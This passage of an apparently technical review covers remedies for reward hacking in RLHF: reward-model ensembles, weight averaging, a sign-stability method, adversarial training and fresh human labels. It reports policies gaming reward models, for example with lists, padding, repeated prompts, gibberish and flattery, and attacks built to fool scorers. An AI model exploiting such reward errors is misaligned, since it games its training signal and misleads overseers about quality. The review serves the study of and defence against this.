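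Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger evaluation model to check for overoptimization in reinforcement learning. They found it most often with single reward models, in many cases with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Their conclusion is therefore less optimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, who varied only the fine-tuning and took preferences from a gold model instead of people.

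Some exploits persisted even with separately pretrained ensembles. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favor it. After training, about half of the answers used it, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three of its five members. Models in an ensemble can therefore share an error that raters don't make. In the summarization task, summaries roughly doubled in length, while policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

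Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement gives no warning of this. If the models' errors have equal variance and the models share the same offset on each prompt, the expected disagreement among k of them is

(1 − c)(k − 1)/k

With five models and c = 0.6, this comes to 0.32. The other 0.68 of the variance stays in the mean, where a search can exploit it. As c rises, the mean becomes less reliable while the models appear to agree more.

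Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. If all the models overrate lists by 2 points, their scores are identical to those that models without the error would give if lists really were 2 points better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer key or new human judgments.

The remaining error does more harm when the search is larger. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the model overrates the highest-scoring of K responses by at most √(2v · log K) on average, not counting any error shared by all responses to the prompt. Averaging five models with c = 0.6 lets a developer search about 160 responses with the same bound that a single model gives for 32. If the five models' errors were independent, the developer could search more than 30 million.

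In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. Afrin and Shihab measured those errors against another reward model's scores, so random errors in that model look like errors shared by all four. The true figure could therefore be higher than 1.5, or it could be lower if the reference model shares the four models' mistakes and so hides them.

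Another test avoided this problem by using grade-school math problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and five reward models scored them. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a right answer on 10 percent of the problems, although about 37 percent had at least one right solution among the 32. The full ensemble did 2.8 percentage points better than the average single model. Using the lowest score, adding a variance penalty, or weighting the models by their correlations did not clearly beat the plain mean, though a test this small could have missed a modest difference.

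### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five models also needs about five times the memory and computation of one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights into a single network. This works because the models are all fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, so their weights stay close enough that averaging the weights of two models gives a network at least as accurate as the mean of their accuracies. Networks trained from scratch lack this property, even if they start from the same random weights.

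Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging removes memorized labels that an ensemble would keep. Suppose a network stores a wrong label along one internal path, where two weights multiply each other and their product is added to the score. Two models memorize the same label on different paths. Each has two weights of 1 on its own path and two weights of 0 on the other, so each overrates the response by 1 point, and so does the average of their scores. Averaging the weights turns all four into 0.5, and the error becomes

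0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

With ten models and ten paths, the error would fall to 0.1. Averaging would not weaken a general pattern that every model learned on the same path.

Weight averaging reduces stored label noise, even though every model saw the same wrong labels, if each run stores the wrong label in a different place and the network has several layers. Several layers are needed because averaging weights and averaging scores give the same result when the score is a plain weighted sum.

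Ramé and colleagues made the models differ by varying the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings, and by starting them from different points in the preceding fine-tuning stage. In reinforcement learning on summaries, averaging more models raised the reward given by a separate control model and delayed the collapse of that reward. A policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4 percent of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, as judged by a metric they call the preference oracle.

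Weight averaging is less suited to areas where preference data is sparse, because it requires models with shared pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining leads models to make similar errors. It also cannot remove an error that the models share with the raters, because every model would learn that error as a general pattern.

### Verdicts that a small change would reverse

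A developer with only one reward model can ask how much that model would have to change to reverse its rating of a response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this question. Like GRPO, the method subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get the response's advantage, A. Training makes a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that changes the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

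The reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features. Let h be a response's features and h̄ the group's average features. If the last layer's weights change by a total length of τ, the advantage changes by at most τ times the distance between h and h̄. The sign is therefore safe against any change smaller than

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues multiply each response's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how much change the developer wants to guard against. Suppose two responses both score 1 point above the group's average, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average features, giving Δ values of 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first response's advantage shrinks to 0.6 and the second's becomes −1, so the policy learns to avoid the second response.

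An unusual response therefore needs a larger lead before the policy learns to produce it more often. But the same rule works in reverse for low scores. A response at a distance of 10 that scores 1 point below average would get an advantage of +1, so the policy would learn to produce it more often.

Ono and colleagues got the idea for their method from randomized smoothing, which averages over random changes to the input. Their method instead takes the worst case over small changes to the reward model, so that one model stands in for many similar ones. The guarantee covers only changes to the last layer, and it ensures stability, not correctness. However, Δ also predicted fairly well which signs would survive random changes to the whole network (rank correlation 0.72).

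The table below gives the percentage of responses that a gold model preferred to human-written references. The ensemble consisted of three smaller reward models with a variance penalty. BSPO, Dai and colleagues' method, penalizes unlikely words. AdvPO optimizes against a pessimistic reward within an uncertainty range calculated from the reward model's training data.

| Task and policy | Before training | No remedy | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | Sign method |
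|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

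The sign method did best in five of the six settings, though by small margins for the 3-billion-parameter policies. The ensemble did worse than no remedy on all four summary tasks. The small size of its member models may explain part of this, but larger ones did not help the Pythia 1B policy. Ono and colleagues tuned each method by its gold-model win rate, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

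The gold model's labels contained no added noise, so these gains come mainly from handling thin coverage. The method helped most when the reward model was trained on only 116,000 comparisons, and less as the data grew. It did not replace the KL penalty, because the gold reward still collapsed when the penalty's strength was 0.001. It also does not correct errors that the reward model makes with high confidence, such as a large bonus for a flattering opening that most raters enjoy.

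### Training on texts that fool the model

The remedies so far take what the reward model has learned as given. Adversarial training changes it by adding responses that the model scores too highly to its training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, find these responses by training a second policy to attack the reward model. This policy gets a higher reward when the target model scores a response highly and another reward model scores it very low.

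Four people judged a sample of the attacks on three leading reward models. The attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time against the model with 27 billion parameters, 83 percent against the one with 70 billion and 79 percent against the one with 340 billion. Ordinary training that ran for too long produced successful attacks only 18 to 24 percent of the time.

Each reward model had a different weakness. The first gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the second to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly to the 27-billion-parameter model and not at all between the other two. People reject these responses, and other models mostly don't make the same errors, so averaging over different models should reduce the errors.

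Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of the attacks with ordinary responses, marked the ordinary response as the better one in each pair, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on real preference data could improve for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality started to decline later. The procedure took three times the computing time of standard RLHF, and adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks resembled one another.

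In their experiments, disagreement between models had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05) on the starting policy's ordinary responses, but a correlation of −0.70 on the attacks, which were far from the training data. A variance penalty may therefore mostly add noise early in training and become informative only once the policy has moved far from its starting point.

The attack searches for responses on which the two reward models disagree, so it misses a bad response that both overrate. The procedure adds examples where coverage was sparse, and it may expose a memorized mistake if the second model did not memorize the same one. But it uses no new human labels, and it can't correct an error that both models learned from the raters.

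Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. They trained reward models with 3 billion parameters and penalized them whenever an altered response outscored the original. In the first three attacks below, a search edited a rejected response for up to 512 rounds to try to make it outscore the preferred one. The fourth attack succeeded if an irrelevant sentence raised a good response's score. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

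| Reward model trained on | Typos and word changes | Swaps chosen with the model's gradient | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered texts | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Typos and word changes | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-chosen swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
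| Several methods combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training on paraphrases comes closest to the averaging that the smoothing argument requires for responses that score well in only one wording. It taught the model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, but it hardly reduced any of the attacks, probably because paraphrases made by a language model are all fluent, while an attack can use typos and strange word choices.

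After the combined training, plausible word swaps succeeded almost as often as before, though they needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. The gain in RLHF was small but statistically significant. At the stronger of two KL penalties, a language model judge preferred policies trained with the more robust reward model in 46.1 percent of comparisons and those trained with the ordinary one in 39.9 percent. The policies trained with the robust model also stayed closer to their starting point. The most heavily trained reward model predicted ordinary preferences slightly worse than one without adversarial training but still produced better policies, so accuracy on ordinary pairs did not measure the whole benefit.

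### Judges that sample their verdicts

Like a noisy human rater, a language model that samples the words of its verdict can judge the same pair of answers differently each time, but only the random part of its error changes from call to call. If it prefers a padded answer to a better, shorter one in 70 percent of its samples, a policy that learns from many verdicts will follow that preference. Taking the majority of nine verdicts makes the error worse, because the padded answer then wins about 90 percent of the time.

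Sampling has the drawback of making ratings noisy again, which delays good changes as much as bad ones. If the judge output its probability of approval, a single comparison would reveal a small difference between two styles, while finding it from sampled verdicts could take hundreds.

Yan and colleagues' reward model also uses random scores, but only during fitting. It has several output layers on one shared network, and each layer produces the mean and standard deviation of a score distribution. During fitting, the model draws its score at random from that distribution, which trains it to output a larger standard deviation where it is less certain. For the main score in policy training, it uses the mean from the most confident layer.

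Averaging a judge's verdicts over different versions of the input can remove a bias that repeated sampling leaves in place. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a language model to compare two policies, they showed it each pair of responses in both orders, which canceled any preference for the response shown first, and sampled eight verdicts per order, which reduced randomness. The judge had not been trained on the reward models' preference data, and it detected more reward hacking than an evaluation model that had.

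A judge with a different origin may therefore lack some of a reward model's errors, but it has others. In Yan and colleagues' evaluation, a group of AI annotators agreed with human experts about 64 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for ordinary human annotators.

### Going back to the raters

Of these remedies, only retraining on fresh human labels adds new information about what people prefer. As examples of periodic retraining, Coste and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues' assistant, which was updated weekly, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues that helped establish modern RLHF.

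Fresh labels are especially informative about errors that the policy has begun to exploit, because the overrated features become more common in its responses. Suppose a reward model overrates jargon, and 2 percent of the starting policy's responses contain it. Among 1,000 comparisons of randomly paired responses, only about 39 would have jargon on just one side, and the standard error of the fitted weight on jargon would be about 0.32 points. Once training had raised the share of responses with jargon to half, about 500 of 1,000 new comparisons would have it on just one side, and the standard error would fall to 0.09 points.

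This advantage disappears if the developer waits too long. Once every response contains jargon, comparing two current responses can't show whether the jargon helps. Pairing new responses with older ones restores the contrast.

The same process can correct a brittle exploit, because a phrase that fools the reward model becomes common once the policy learns it. New raters would mostly reject the phrase, just as they would mostly not repeat another rater's careless choice. Fresh labels therefore reduce both the gaps in coverage and the label noise stored in the reward model. The new labels are noisy too, and a reward model can memorize their mistakes, but these are unlikely to favor the same responses as the old ones. An exploit that depended on one version of the reward model may stop working in the next.

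Ramé and colleagues cite the continuous need for annotation and computing as the main drawback of retraining on new labels. Other remedies, such as ensembles, could limit the damage between updates, but Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help as much when developers also retrain.

Fresh labels do not correct errors that most raters share, such as the crowdworkers' preference for responses with broken web addresses. Correcting that error requires changing how they judge, for example by instructing them to open each link before choosing.
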